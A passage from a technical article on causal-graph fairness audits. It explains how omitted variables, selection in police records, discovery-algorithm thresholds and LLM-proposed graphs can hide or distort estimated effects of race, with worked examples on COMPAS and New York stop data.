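Dropping education from the data instead changes the coefficient of race to −3 + 2 × (−1) = −5, all of which appears to be a direct effect. This is the correct total effect, but −2 of it is actually indirect, through education. The error could matter in court, since a direct effect suggests disparate treatment.

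If race is in the data but has no arrows in the graph, every estimated effect of race is 0 and the coefficient of education is 2.6. If race is missing from the data, the auditor can't estimate any effect of race, and the coefficient of education is again 2.6, which overstates the value of a unit of education by 30%.

Suppose we add age to the example. Being under 25 lowers the score by 2 points and does not affect education, and 70% of the group with R = 1 are under 25, against 30% of the other group. Age is then a confounder. Regressing the under-25 indicator on race gives a slope of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so leaving age out adds −2 × 0.4 = −0.8 to the coefficient of race. The estimated direct effect of race changes from −3 to −3.8 and the estimated total effect from −5 to −5.8, because both now include a spurious difference due to age.

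The omitted variable can also be a common cause of education and the score, such as help from parents. Suppose this help is unrelated to race, accounts for half the variance of the noise in education, and adds one point to the score for each unit. Among people of the same race, each extra unit of education then goes with half a unit more help, so the estimated coefficient of education rises from 2 to 2.5. Education is a collider, caused by both race and parental help, so holding it fixed links the two. Among people with the same education, those with R = 1 had half a unit more help on average, because they reached that level despite a disadvantage. The estimated direct effect of race therefore shrinks from −3 to −2.5, while the indirect effect grows to −2.5 and the total remains −5.

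| What the graph leaves out | Direct | Indirect | Total | Observed gap not accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| Arrow from race to score | 0 | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Arrow from race to education | −3 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Education (mediator) | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| All arrows from race (isolated attribute) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Race itself | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Unknown |
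| Age (confounder of race and score) | −3.8 | −2 | −5.8 | 0 |
| Parental help (common cause of education and score) | −2.5 | −2.5 | −5 | 0 |

The last column shows which mistakes an auditor can catch with a simple check. When the graph lacks an arrow between measured variables, the effects it implies do not add up to the gap in the data, so the auditor can see the discrepancy. When a mediator or confounder is missing, the effects add up exactly but are still wrong. The auditor then has to rely on the list of variables drawn up beforehand and on methods that bound the influence of unmeasured variables.

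### An audit of sex that leaves out race

An auditor who wants to estimate only the effect of sex might leave out race to keep the graph simple. If sex and race are independent in the population, the slope from regressing race on sex is zero, so leaving out race does not bias the estimated total effect of sex, however strongly race affects the outcome.

That effect is an average, however. If women score 1 point lower than men in one racial group and 5 points lower in another of the same size, the audit gives a single figure of −3, which is wrong for both. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, found that in New York being Black multiplied the risk of police force by much less for women than for men. Being male therefore multiplied the risk by more among Black civilians than among white ones, which an audit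 of sex without race would not show.

Race and sex can be independent in the population but correlated in the dataset. Suppose the data cover only law school applicants, being in the group with R = 1 rather than R = 0 lowers an applicant's score by 5 points, and sex has no effect on the score. The two racial groups are the same size, but 40% of men and 15% of women apply in the group with R = 0, compared with 10% of both in the group with R = 1. The group with R = 1 then makes up 10 / 50 = 20% of male applicants and 10 / 25 = 40% of female applicants. The slope of race on sex is therefore 0.2, so if the audit leaves out race, the estimated effect of being a woman is to lower the score by 5 × 0.2 = 1 point.

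Applying is a collider, and the dataset holds it fixed. The false effect would disappear if women applied at, say, half the rate of men in both racial groups, because the racial mix would then be the same for each sex. Fawkes and colleagues argue that we should not expect this balance, since causal models usually assume that effects do not cancel exactly. In this example, the auditor can solve the problem by putting race back, because men and women of the same race have the same average score.

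Adding an omitted variable back into the analysis does not help when selection into the data depends on something nobody recorded. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a disability that halves the time a student can study. A student who applies to law school despite this disability is probably exceptional, and would have outperformed most other applicants without it. But a standard causal model fitted to applicants predicts that the same student would have been average without the disability.

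### Police records and the people nobody stopped

Police records raise the same problem, which researchers have debated in detail. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) use the encounter as their unit of analysis, meaning any occasion on which an officer sees a civilian. They ask whether the officer would have acted differently toward a comparable civilian of another race who was in the same place and behaving the same way. The records include only encounters that led to a stop. If race affects who gets stopped, and an officer's suspicion affects both the stop and the use of force, the stop is a collider.

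In a hypothetical example, officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white civilians, and in each group 100 are committing assault and 100 are jaywalking. The officers stop everyone committing assault but only the Black jaywalkers. They use force in 40% of stops for assault and 10% of stops for jaywalking, regardless of the person's race.

| | Black civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 200 | 100 |
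| Uses of force | 40 + 10 = 50 | 40 |
| Force per stop | 25% | 40% |
| Force per encounter | 5% | 4% |

Officers used force on 50 of the 200 Black civilians they stopped. If those civilians had been white, the officers would have stopped only 100 of them and used force on 40. Race therefore accounts for 10 uses of force, or 5 per 100 stops. The stop records alone show an apparent bias of 15 points against white civilians.

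This reasoning leads to a correction. Let ρ be the share of stopped minority civilians whom the police would not have stopped had they been white. Those people would have experienced no force, and the rest would have experienced it at the white rate. The effect of race among stopped minority civilians is therefore

difference in force per stop + ρ × force rate among stopped white civilians

In the example, ρ is one half and the effect is −15 + 0.5 × 40 = 5 points.

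Knox and colleagues applied the correction to about 5 million stops by the New York Police Department between 2003 and 2013. Because ρ cannot be estimated from stop records alone, they used two earlier studies. One implied that 32% of stops of Black civilians went beyond what differences in past arrest rates could explain. The other found that stops produced evidence of the suspected crime 3.8% of the time for white civilians and 2.5% of the time for Black civilians. If the extra stops never produced evidence, they would have to make up 34% of stops of Black civilians to lower the rate that far. If they sometimes did, the share would be higher.

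Without the correction, an estimated 10% of the 779,894 uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians would not have occurred had the civilians been white. With it, the estimate is 39%, and the estimated number of people handcuffed because of race rises from 10,000 to about 56,000.

Adding control variables and correcting for selection can move an estimate in opposite directions. Before any controls, Hispanic civilians experienced 64 more uses of force per 1,000 stops than white civilians. Controlling for precinct, behaviour and other circumstances reduced the difference to 15, as expected if confounding had inflated the first figure. Correcting for selection then raised it to between 79 and 88.

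The published figures have had two small corrections. The *Erratum* (2020) lowered a figure in the text, for Hispanic suspects pushed against a wall because of race, from at least 26 per 1,000 encounters to at least 22. In the *Corrigendum*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) reported that a table of estimates for Black civilians had used a ρ of 0.35, not the stated 0.32. They describe the resulting changes as slight.

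### The dispute over the correction

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, object that selection is less of an obstacle when a different person makes the later decision. For example, a prosecutor reads a file after an arrest and decides whether to charge the person. If the analyst has everything in that file that matters to the decision, comparing similar cases shows how the prosecutor responds to race, even if the arrests were discriminatory. Any remaining bias is ordinary omitted-variable bias from the parts of the file the analyst lacks.

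In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo reply that this doesn't solve the problem for studies of force, where the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and nobody records the officer's suspicion. The method works only if stops are free of racial bias, no unrecorded factor influences both decisions, or separate biases happen to cancel. Gaebler and colleagues themselves say that discrimination in police use of force is challenging to measure.

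Much of the disagreement is about which effect to measure. In the invented example, an analyst who knew the offence could compare Black and white people stopped for assault, find that police used force against 40% of each group, and correctly conclude that race made no difference after the stop. This analysis would miss the ten uses of force against Black jaywalkers, because police stopped no white jaywalkers to compare them with. Holding the stop fixed removes the effect of race that passes through the stop, much as deleting the arrow to education removed the indirect effect on the score.

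Knox and colleagues also maintain that uncorrected estimates always understate discrimination. *Bias both ways* shows that this depends on their assumption that stops made because of race involve force no more often than other stops. In its counterexample, half of the officers make few stops but are very violent towards the minority civilians they stop. Police use force in 300 of 800 stops of minority civilians and 60 of 600 stops of white civilians. These rates differ by 0.28, but the average effect of race among everyone stopped is 0.26, so the uncorrected estimate overstates discrimination.

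However, the objection does not apply to the figures of 39% and 56,000, because they concern only stopped minority civilians, and the correction for that group does not use the disputed assumption. In the same example, police would have used force against those 800 people 60 times had they been white, so the effect is (300 − 60) / 800 = 0.30, and the uncorrected 0.28 is still too low. The two figures do depend on a good value for ρ, complete records of stops, no stops of white civilians whom police would have ignored had they belonged to a minority, and encounters that are comparable between white and minority civilians. If police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, for instance, the analyst has to adjust for neighbourhood.

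### Estimating who is missing

Zhao and colleagues avoid ρ by comparing the racial mix of stops with the racial mix of encounters. They multiply the ratio of force rates per stop by

(Black stops / white stops) ÷ (Black encounters / white encounters)

In the invented example, this gives (25 / 40) × (2 / 1) = 1.25, which matches the ratio of 5% to 4% per encounter. For New York, the uncorrected ratio was 1.29, so stopped Black civilians had a 29% higher risk of force than stopped white civilians. The corrected ratio was 13.6 using encounter data from one survey and 32.3 using data from another.

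The wide range shows how much the estimates depend on the outside data. Neither survey counts how often police see people of each race. One describes who lives in the area, and Knox and colleagues distrust population figures because police often stop people who live elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues also lacked data on visible features of the encounters, which may have inflated the estimates, though they doubt this could explain such large ratios. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024), another study of New York, uses sensitivity analysis to test how far its results depend on assumptions like these.

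More recently, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, used differences between officers to estimate the missing group from arrest records in Chicago and Seattle. They assume that officers on the same assignment meet the same people, and that the officers who make the most arrests would arrest anyone a colleague would. The people those officers arrest would then have the same racial mix as everyone at risk of arrest. Black civilians were 56% of those arrested but about 49% of those at risk.

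The correction has the same form as before. The two shares imply that about a quarter of the arrests of Black civilians would not have happened at the arrest rate for everyone else:

1 − (49 / 51) × (44 / 56) = 0.245

Force occurred in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black civilians, and the uncorrected gap was 0.55 percentage points. The corrected gap is 0.55 + 0.245 × 2.3 = 1.1 points. About 70% of the corrected gap remains when comparing people of the same sex and age who were arrested for the same type of offence. The correction is far smaller than the one for New York, partly because it covers only people whom at least one officer would arrest, and so leaves out any bias in whom the police approach.

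Goncalves and colleagues also roughly estimated that correcting for selection into arrest would triple the racial gap in pretrial detention found in an earlier study. COMPAS informs pretrial detention decisions in Broward County, and the COMPAS data also start at arrest, so they would need the same kind of correction.

The most direct solution is to collect data on people whom the police did not stop. Knox and colleagues suggested photographing passing cars with highway cameras and matching the number plates to records of stops. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) takes a similar approach, using location data from 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. The data include each driver's speed even when no officer stopped them. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely to be cited for speeding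 than white drivers travelling at the same speed.

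## Why discovery algorithms remove race from the graph

Discovery algorithms are designed to delete edges, because a graph that joins every pair of variables is compatible with any data and so can't show an auditor which variables are independent. Each algorithm has its own rule for deleting edges, and none of these rules singles out race. Edges from race are still especially likely to be deleted, because racial groups are often small and race may act through several weak routes.

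### PC: one insignificant test deletes an edge

The PC algorithm begins with an edge between every pair of variables. It then tests each pair for independence, first with nothing held fixed, then with one neighbouring variable held fixed, then with two, and so on. If any test finds no significant association, PC deletes the edge and never tests that pair again. Finally, it works out the directions of the remaining edges as far as the data allow.

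The usual test for continuous data relies on the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two variables after removing the linear influence of the variables held fixed. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, give the details. Let r be the partial correlation in the data, n the number of cases and k the number of variables held fixed. PC computes

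z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

and deletes the edge if

√(n − k − 3) × |z| ≤ c

The cut-off c is 1.96 at the 5% significance level and 2.58 at the 1% level. With 1,000 cases and nothing held fixed, an edge survives the test if |r| is above 0.062 at the 5% level or 0.081 at the 1% level.

In a drug trial, a strict significance level is cautious because it guards against reporting an effect that does not exist. In PC, a strict level also guards against false edges, but it makes edges easier to delete. Deleting an edge between race and another variable amounts to claiming that race has no direct influence on that variable, when the test has only failed to find enough evidence that it does. An auditor whose main worry is losing race should therefore choose a looser level, such as 10% or 20%, and accept some false edges.

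When observations are scarce, Kalisch and Bühlmann prefer a small set of reliable edges to a larger set with more errors. In their simulations, 91% of the edges that the PC algorithm found were correct. They also argue that the algorithm is rather insensitive to the significance level, but they measured accuracy across whole random graphs, and a single weak edge can still be lost. With 1,000 cases and a correlation of 0.07 between race and a score, the edge between them survives PC's first test at the 5% level but is removed at the 1% level.

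Repeated testing increases the risk that PC deletes a real edge. If race has five other neighbours in the current graph, PC could test race's edge to the score while holding any of 32 sets of those neighbours fixed, and it deletes the edge after one insignificant result. If each test had a 90% chance of detecting a real association and the tests were independent, the edge would survive four of them only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Tests on the same data tend to give similar results, so the true figure would be higher, but usually still below 90%.

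### GES: an edge must improve the fit by more than its penalty

GES works in the other direction, according to the supplement to Binkytė and colleagues' paper. It starts with no edges and repeatedly adds whichever edge most improves a score. When no addition helps, it removes edges one at a time as long as that improves the score. The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each coefficient in the model to a measure of misfit. In the version used here, lower values are better.

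For a linear model with normally distributed noise, the misfit for an outcome Y is n × ln(residual variance), apart from a constant. Suppose GES considers adding an arrow from race to Y. Let ρ be the partial correlation between race and Y, given the causes that Y already has in the graph. The new arrow multiplies Y's residual variance by 1 − ρ², so the misfit changes by n × ln(1 − ρ²), which is a negative number. The model also gains one coefficient, which adds ln n to the penalty. The arrow improves the score if the fall in misfit is larger than the penalty:

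−n × ln(1 − ρ²) > ln n

Nandy, Hauser and Maathuis (2015), in *High-dimensional consistency in score-based and hybrid structure learning*, prove the same rule in different notation. They point out that GES is therefore in effect a series of conditional independence tests, much like PC. The derivation above also holds when race is coded 0 or 1, because race is a predictor in the regression and predictors don't have to be normally distributed.

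The table gives the smallest correlation that each rule keeps. The values for PC are for tests that don't condition on any other variables. The first two sample sizes are typical of small clinical datasets, and the last is the number of defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS counts.

| Cases | PC at the 5% level | PC at the 1% level | GES with BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 299 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
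| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| 7,214 | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.035 |

BIC becomes stricter relative to PC as the sample grows. Its penalty corresponds to a significance level of about 3% with 100 cases, 0.9% with 1,000 and 0.3% with 7,214. Under both methods, the strength of association needed to keep an edge still falls towards zero, so a large enough sample will lead them to keep a real edge unless other effects mask it.

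### Why small groups lose their edges

The correlation between race and an outcome depends on the size of the gap between groups and also on the size of the groups. Let p be one group's share of the cases. Let d be the gap between that group and everyone else, in standard deviations of the variation in the outcome that its other causes leave unexplained. A variable that is 1 for a share p of the cases and 0 for the rest has a variance of p(1 − p). The gap therefore adds p(1 − p)d² to an unexplained variance of 1, and if group membership is unrelated to the outcome's other causes,

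ρ² = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

Take a gap of 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows what happens to the edge under GES as the group shrinks.

| Group's share | Correlation | Expected result with 1,000 cases | Cases needed to keep the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.148 | Kept | 250 |
| 20% | 0.119 | Kept | 420 |
| 10% | 0.090 | Barely kept | 830 |
| 5% | 0.065 | Dropped | 1,750 |
| 2% | 0.042 | Dropped | 4,800 |

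Each member of the group faces the same disadvantage in every row. An audit of 1,000 people would be expected to detect that disadvantage if the group makes up half the population, but to report a direct effect of zero if it makes up 5%. Because of sampling error, results would vary, and GES would keep the edge in about 98% of samples for the larger group and 29% for the smaller one.

Each sample size in the last column includes between about 80 and 125 members of the group, so the number of members matters far more than the total. Collecting more data on the small group is therefore much more effective than adding people from the majority, which can even make the algorithm more likely to remove race. In a dataset of 1,000 people with 50 group members, the improvement in fit is 4.3 and the penalty is 6.9. Adding 9,000 people from the majority raises the improvement only to 4.5, but raises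 the penalty to 9.2.

Variables that predict race further increase the number of cases needed. If neighbourhood is in the graph as a cause of the outcome and accounts for half the variance of race, only the other half can be used to detect a direct effect of race. The equal-sized groups in the first row would then need about 570 cases instead of 250.

Detailed racial categories also increase the BIC penalty for including the arrow. Five categories require four coefficients, so the penalty is four times as large as it is with two categories. With 1,000 cases, the correlation between the outcome and all the categories together would have to exceed 0.165 for BIC to favor keeping the arrow. Merging the categories into White and non-White avoids the larger penalty, but averaging across groups can hide a large effect on one of them. An auditor can instead run the test separately for each group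 of interest.

### NOTEARS and DAGMA: penalties, cut-offs and units

NOTEARS replaces the search over edges with a search over numbers. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, represent a graph as a table of weights, in which each weight is the change in one variable per unit of another and a weight of zero means no arrow. The algorithm looks for the table that minimises

(total squared prediction error) / 2n + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

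subject to a smooth equation that rules out cycles. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which pulls every weight towards zero and makes some of them exactly zero. The larger λ is, the fewer arrows remain.

The penalty reduces the estimated effect of race more when one group is small. If race is the only cause of a variable and its true effect is a positive number b, minimising the formula gives a weight of b − λ / (p(1 − p)), or zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.01, the penalty reduces the weight by 0.04 when the groups are equal in size and by 0.21 when one group makes up 5% of the cases. An effect of 0.3 would shrink to 0.26 and 0.09 respectively.

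NOTEARS then sets every weight below a fixed cut-off to zero. This removes small numerical errors that could leave a cycle in the graph and reduces the number of false edges. Zheng and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.3 and described it as suboptimal but reasonable across many settings, but the true weights in their main simulations were all between 0.5 and 2 in size, so the cut-off lay below every real effect. Both weights in the example above are smaller than 0.3. More data would not keep them in the graph, because the cut-off doesn't shrink as the sample grows. DirectLiNGAM, another algorithm that Binkytė and colleagues describe, also sets small coefficients to zero.

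A fixed cut-off also makes the graph depend on the units of measurement. Suppose race lowers annual income by $3,000. The weight is −3,000 if income is in dollars, −3 if it is in thousands of dollars and −0.03 if it is in hundreds of thousands. NOTEARS deletes the arrow only in the last case, although the data contain the same information. Units also affect the fit, because the algorithm adds up squared errors across all variables and variables with large values dominate the total.

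Auditors can avoid arbitrary units by standardising each variable to a standard deviation of 1, but the weights then depend on group size again. In the earlier example, race lowers education by 1 unit and directly lowers the score by 3 points. If the noise in the score also has a variance of 1 and the groups are equal in size, the standardised weights of both arrows from race are −0.45, so the cut-off keeps them. If the group with R = 1 makes up only 5% of the cases, the weights are −0.21 for education and −0.26 for the score. The cut-off then deletes both arrows and leaves race isolated in the graph, even though being in that group lowers the score by 5 points in total.

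*DAGMA* (2022) presents an algorithm of the same name that uses the same kind of sparsity penalty but a different equation for ruling out cycles. That equation affects only weights in a cycle. Once no arrows lead into race, its outgoing arrows can't be part of a cycle, so only the sparsity penalty shrinks their weights towards zero. The paper also proves that its procedure ends in a graph without cycles, so DAGMA doesn't need a cut-off to remove them. An auditor can therefore look at the small weights on arrows from race before deciding whether to drop them.

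### Effects that cancel

The problems so far come from weak signals and fixed cut-offs. PC can also delete a strong effect in a large sample if another effect cancels it. Suppose a training programme gives the group with R = 1 an extra unit of education, while the score marks members of the same group down by 2 points:

E = R + noise

Y = 2E − 2R + noise

As before, the groups are equal in size and both noise terms have variance 1. The direct effect of race is −2. The indirect effect, measured forward, is 1 × 2 = +2, so the total effect is 0 and race is uncorrelated with the score.

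PC deletes the edge between race and the score in its first round of tests, which hold no other variables fixed. Because the edge is already gone, PC never runs the test that would have revealed the mistake. With education held fixed, the partial correlation between race and the score is −0.67.

PC also gets the direction of one remaining edge wrong. Race and the score are each associated with education but not with each other, as a collider would produce, so PC draws arrows from both of them into education. An auditor who knows that the score comes last would reverse the arrow from the score, giving race → education → score. Regressing the score on education alone then gives a coefficient of 2 + (−2) × 0.2 = 1.6, by the omitted-variable formula.

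| | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Effects from the learned graph | 0 | +1.6 | +1.6 |

The audit would report that the system favours the group with R = 1 and would miss the 2-point penalty. The check from the previous section still works, because the graph implies a gap of 1.6 but the data show none.

PC assumes *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph and none arises because effects happen to cancel. Kalisch and Bühlmann defend this assumption by noting that unfaithful distributions are a vanishingly small share of the distributions a given graph allows. If the coefficients were drawn at random, the probability of an exact cancellation would be zero.

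That defence is weaker in a fairness audit, because people choose some of the coefficients. A developer who adjusts a score until all racial groups have the same average creates an exact cancellation on purpose. A near-cancellation can also make PC drop the edge. If the direct effect were −2.1 instead of −2, the correlation between race and the score would be −0.022, and PC would need about 7,700 cases for an even chance of keeping the edge at the 5% level. Proofs that PC and GES work with very many variables therefore assume *strong faithfulness*, which requires every non-zero partial correlation to exceed a minimum size. Nandy and colleagues say strong faithfulness is probably the most criticised of their assumptions.

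Unrestricted GES makes the same mistake as PC in this example, because the collider graph fits the data perfectly with only two edges. If the auditor fixes the order of the variables before the search, GES has to model the score from race and education, and the partial correlation of −0.67 is easily large enough to keep the arrow from race. Fixing the order doesn't help PC, which deletes the edge before it considers directions. Zheng and colleagues note that least-squares scoring does not need faithfulness, although the penalty and cut-off in NOTEARS can still remove a weak effect.

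### Three ways to question a language model

When a language model proposes a graph without seeing any data, the result depends on what the model learned about the variables in training and how the auditor words the questions. Group size and cancellation have no influence. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compares three approaches.

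Pairwise questioning asks the model, for each pair of variables, whether A causes B, B causes A, or neither. For 11 variables this takes 55 requests. The prompt in this study does not ask whether the cause is direct. If race affects income only through education, the model can correctly answer that race causes income, and the program will record a direct edge between them. This approach therefore tends to produce too many edges.

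Breadth-first questioning needs at most 12 requests for 11 variables. The program asks the model which variables have no causes on the list, then asks about each variable in turn and which others it causes. One answer determines every arrow out of race. If the model omits education from that answer, the program does not ask again.

Whole-graph questioning asks for all the arrows at once. The method that Nagesh and colleagues propose, GoT-CD, uses three requests however many variables there are:

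1. The model drafts several complete graphs, three by default.
2. A program scores the drafts and keeps the best two, and the model merges them using only arrows that appear in at least one of the two.
3. The model edits the merged graph, deleting arrows or adding missing ones, and the program removes any remaining cycles.

The program awards one point per arrow, adds three if the graph has no cycles and subtracts four if it has any. It also subtracts points for very few or very many arrows (fewer than 6 or more than 27 for 11 variables). The score doesn't depend on which variables the arrows connect. A draft that leaves sex or race isolated loses a point or two for the missing arrows, but it can regain those points with arrows between other variables.

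### Instructions to keep the graph sparse

GoT-CD's prompts encourage the model to leave out edges, although its scoring rule does not favor removing them from a graph of ordinary size. The drafting prompt tells the model to "include an edge only when a clear domain mechanism supports it". The editing prompt tells it to remove edges that are "correlational, reverse-causal, or weakly justified" and to prefer a sparse structure to a complete one.

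Nagesh and colleagues tested the method on a graph of Alzheimer's disease in which sex affects a cognitive test score through brain volume. In five runs with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, every draft included at least one arrow from sex. The merged graph kept at least one such arrow in four runs, but the editing step then deleted every arrow from sex in three of those four.

These instructions are likely to work against demographic variables in general. A model can cite a textbook mechanism for an arrow from a protein deposit to brain volume, but the mechanisms that connect race to a criminal record or a salary are more varied, more disputed and harder to put in one sentence. An arrow from race can therefore look "weakly justified" even when the effect is large.

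The rule that each arrow must be a direct cause can also lead a model to omit a correct arrow when a mediator is missing from the list. Suppose race affects prior offences through the intensity of policing. If policing is not on the list, the correct graph has an arrow straight from race to prior offences, because "direct" means only that no listed variable lies in between. A model may still take policing into account, classify race as an indirect cause, and leave out the arrow. An auditor can reduce this risk by defining "direct" in the prompt and asking for a reason whenever the model removes an arrow from race.

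### Arrows that nobody asked about

Some methods use data to decide which questions to put to the model. Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, give each pair of variables a priority, ask the model about the pair with the highest priority, and then update the scores. The priority of a pair (x, y) is

S(x, y) = w₁ × (MI + PC) / 2 + w₂ × 1 / (1 + e^(−c)) + w₃ × 1.5 / (1 + q)

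In the first term, MI is the mutual information between the two variables, a measure of association that also captures non-linear relationships. PC here is their partial correlation. In the second term, c is the model's confidence in its previous answer about the pair, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the words of that answer. In the third, q is the number of times the program has already asked about the pair, so the term favours new questions. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1.

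The program adds an arrow if the model's output is yes and the arrow would not create a cycle. It stops when the highest priority falls below a threshold or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. In principle, the threshold ends the search once only uninformative questions remain.

In the later version of this work, *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, the settings prevent the threshold from ending the search while any pair remains unqueried. For a graph of 15 variables based on US census data, the thresholds were between 0.25 and 0.35 and no weight was below 0.25. The third term is therefore at least 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 for any unqueried pair, which is above the highest threshold. The search ends instead at the limit on rounds, which was between 40 and 100. Since 15 variables allow 210 possible arrows, the program queried fewer than half of them.

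The order of the questions therefore matters, and it depends on the strength of the statistical association. Pairs that have not been asked about share the same value of q and have no confidence from an earlier answer, so only the first term differs between them. With w₁ = 0.3, a pair with a correlation of 0.6 gets about 0.12 from that term, while the 5% group in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.065, gets 0.01. As a result, questions about small groups come last, and the search may end before reaching them.

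An arrow from race can be missing from such a graph because the model rejected it or because the program never queried the model about it. The finished graph looks the same in both cases. On real census data, the 2025 method returned a graph that, in Zanna and Sano's words, "misses key variables like race". An auditor should keep a log of the queries and answers to tell the two cases apart. The auditor can also prevent the second case by querying the model about every arrow out of race before the ranking begins, which takes only 14 queries for 15 variables.

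### Arrows drawn from stereotype

Language models can also make the opposite mistake and add arrows that do not exist. The web text used to train them contains many claims about race, sex and age, some of them prejudiced, and *Uncovering Bias Paths* warns that the models' answers may reflect stereotypes instead of real mechanisms. It found that pairwise and breadth-first questioning both added a false direct arrow from age to income. In the Alzheimer's study by Nagesh and colleagues, pairwise questioning added a false direct arrow from sex to the test score in four of five runs.

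An arrow in a causal graph allows an effect but doesn't require one, so a false arrow does little harm if the rest of the graph is right. Suppose race lowers education by 1 unit, each unit of education adds 2 points to the score, and the graph includes a false arrow from race to the score. Regressing the score on race and education then gives a direct effect of race close to zero.

The harm comes when the model replaces a true arrow with a false one. If it adds an arrow from race to the score and omits the one from education, the auditor gets a direct effect of race of −2, just as if education were missing from the data. The auditor then reports direct discrimination, even though the system responds only to education.

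## What different learned graphs say about the same real data

Discovery algorithms often learn different graphs from the same real data, and those graphs can lead to different findings about discrimination. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) states that the true graphs for three standard fairness datasets are unknown, so it uses graphs that earlier papers built from domain knowledge or with discovery algorithms. Comparing graphs on such data shows how much a finding depends on the graph, but not how accurate the finding is.

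### The arrow between race and age in COMPAS

Binkytė and colleagues learned graphs from five COMPAS variables: race, sex, age, prior offences, and whether the defendant committed a violent crime within two years. The only background knowledge they supplied was a time order: race, sex and age first, then prior offences, then reoffending. They ran PC and FCI at the 1% significance level, along with GES and SBCN. SBCN was designed for studying discrimination and gives each value of a variable, such as "under 25", its own node.

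PC and FCI drew a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while GES and SBCN did not. Binkytė and colleagues regard any direct effect of race as discrimination, so the choice of algorithm determines whether the graph allows for such an effect. A weak association could produce this pattern, because with this many defendants PC keeps slightly weaker edges than GES. Plečko and Bareinboim estimated a direct effect on reoffending close to zero, which also suggests that the association is weak.

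The estimated total effect of race ranged from 5.0 to 12.5 percentage points. The disputed direct arrow did not cause this variation, because Binkytė and colleagues estimate the total effect by comparing the groups after adjusting for confounders, not by multiplying coefficients along the arrows. Leaving out the direct arrow therefore doesn't change the estimate as long as race still has some path to the outcome.

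The estimated effect of race depended on the direction of the arrows that join race to age and sex. If both arrows leave race, nothing confounds its effect, and the total effect is the whole observed gap of 12.5 points. In the FCI graph that gives the lowest estimate, both arrows point towards race, so age and sex are confounders, and adjusting for them leaves 5.0 points. PC and GES can't produce that graph, because two arrows into race would make race a collider and imply different independences.

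The same arrows more strongly influence what Binkytė and colleagues call indirect discrimination. This is the effect of race that runs through age or sex but not through prior offences, which they treat as a legitimate explanation. The figures are in percentage points, and positive values mean discrimination against non-white defendants.

| Assumed directions | PC | GES |
|---|---|---|
| Race → age and race → sex | 9.6 | 8.4 |
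| Race → age and sex → race | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Age → race and race → sex | −6.4 | 0 |

Under PC, reversing the arrow between race and age turns discrimination of 9.6 points against non-white defendants into discrimination of 6.4 points in their favour. Binkytė and colleagues describe this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which adjusting for a variable changes the conclusion. The exact sizes deserve some caution because, in a simple linear model, the effects through age and through sex would roughly add up, and −1.8 and −6.4 don't add up to 9.6. Interactions between the variables or the estimation method may explain the difference.

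An auditor can settle much of this disagreement without an algorithm. A person's race does not change their age, so an arrow from race to age is not credible. The two are associated in these data because of who lives in Broward County and whom the police arrest there. The algorithms could draw the arrow only because race, sex and age shared a place in the time order. If the auditor treats age and sex as confounders, as Plečko and Bareinboim do, this rules out the estimate of 12.5 points and leaves 5.0. Plečko and Bareinboim's figures for reoffending also give a total effect of 5.0 points (−0.1 + 5.1). The exact match is partly luck, since they measured any reoffending, not just violent crime, and their observed gap was 8.2 points.

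### COMPAS scores with no path from race

Background knowledge does not always bring a learned graph closer to an expert's. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, audited the COMPAS score itself. They reduced every variable to two categories, with race as Black or other and the score as above 5 or not, and ran FCI, which allows for hidden common causes and leaves some arrow ends undetermined. They used background knowledge to settle these, ruling out arrows between race, sex and age, and arrows from the criminal record to any of the three, and allowing a hidden common cause wherever one was possible.

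The resulting graph has no directed path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race are zero by construction. The whole gap of 25.4 percentage points therefore counts as spurious, with a 95% interval from 23.5 to 27.7. Under Plečko and Bareinboim's expert graph, 13.7 of 17.5 points, or 78%, were an effect of race. The two audits code race and the score differently, which can explain why the gaps differ in size but is unlikely to explain why race's share is 78% in one audit and zero in the other. Elias Bareinboim co-wrote both papers, so the contrast does not come from rival schools of causal inference.

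Changing a defendant's race in this graph changes nothing else, so the score passes Rho and colleagues' audit under a common definition of counterfactual fairness. They still do not conclude that the score is fair, because they argue that a spurious effect should count as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's output and nobody knows all the variables that produce the association. Their example of such a variable is a defendant's postcode, which the algorithm might use or infer.

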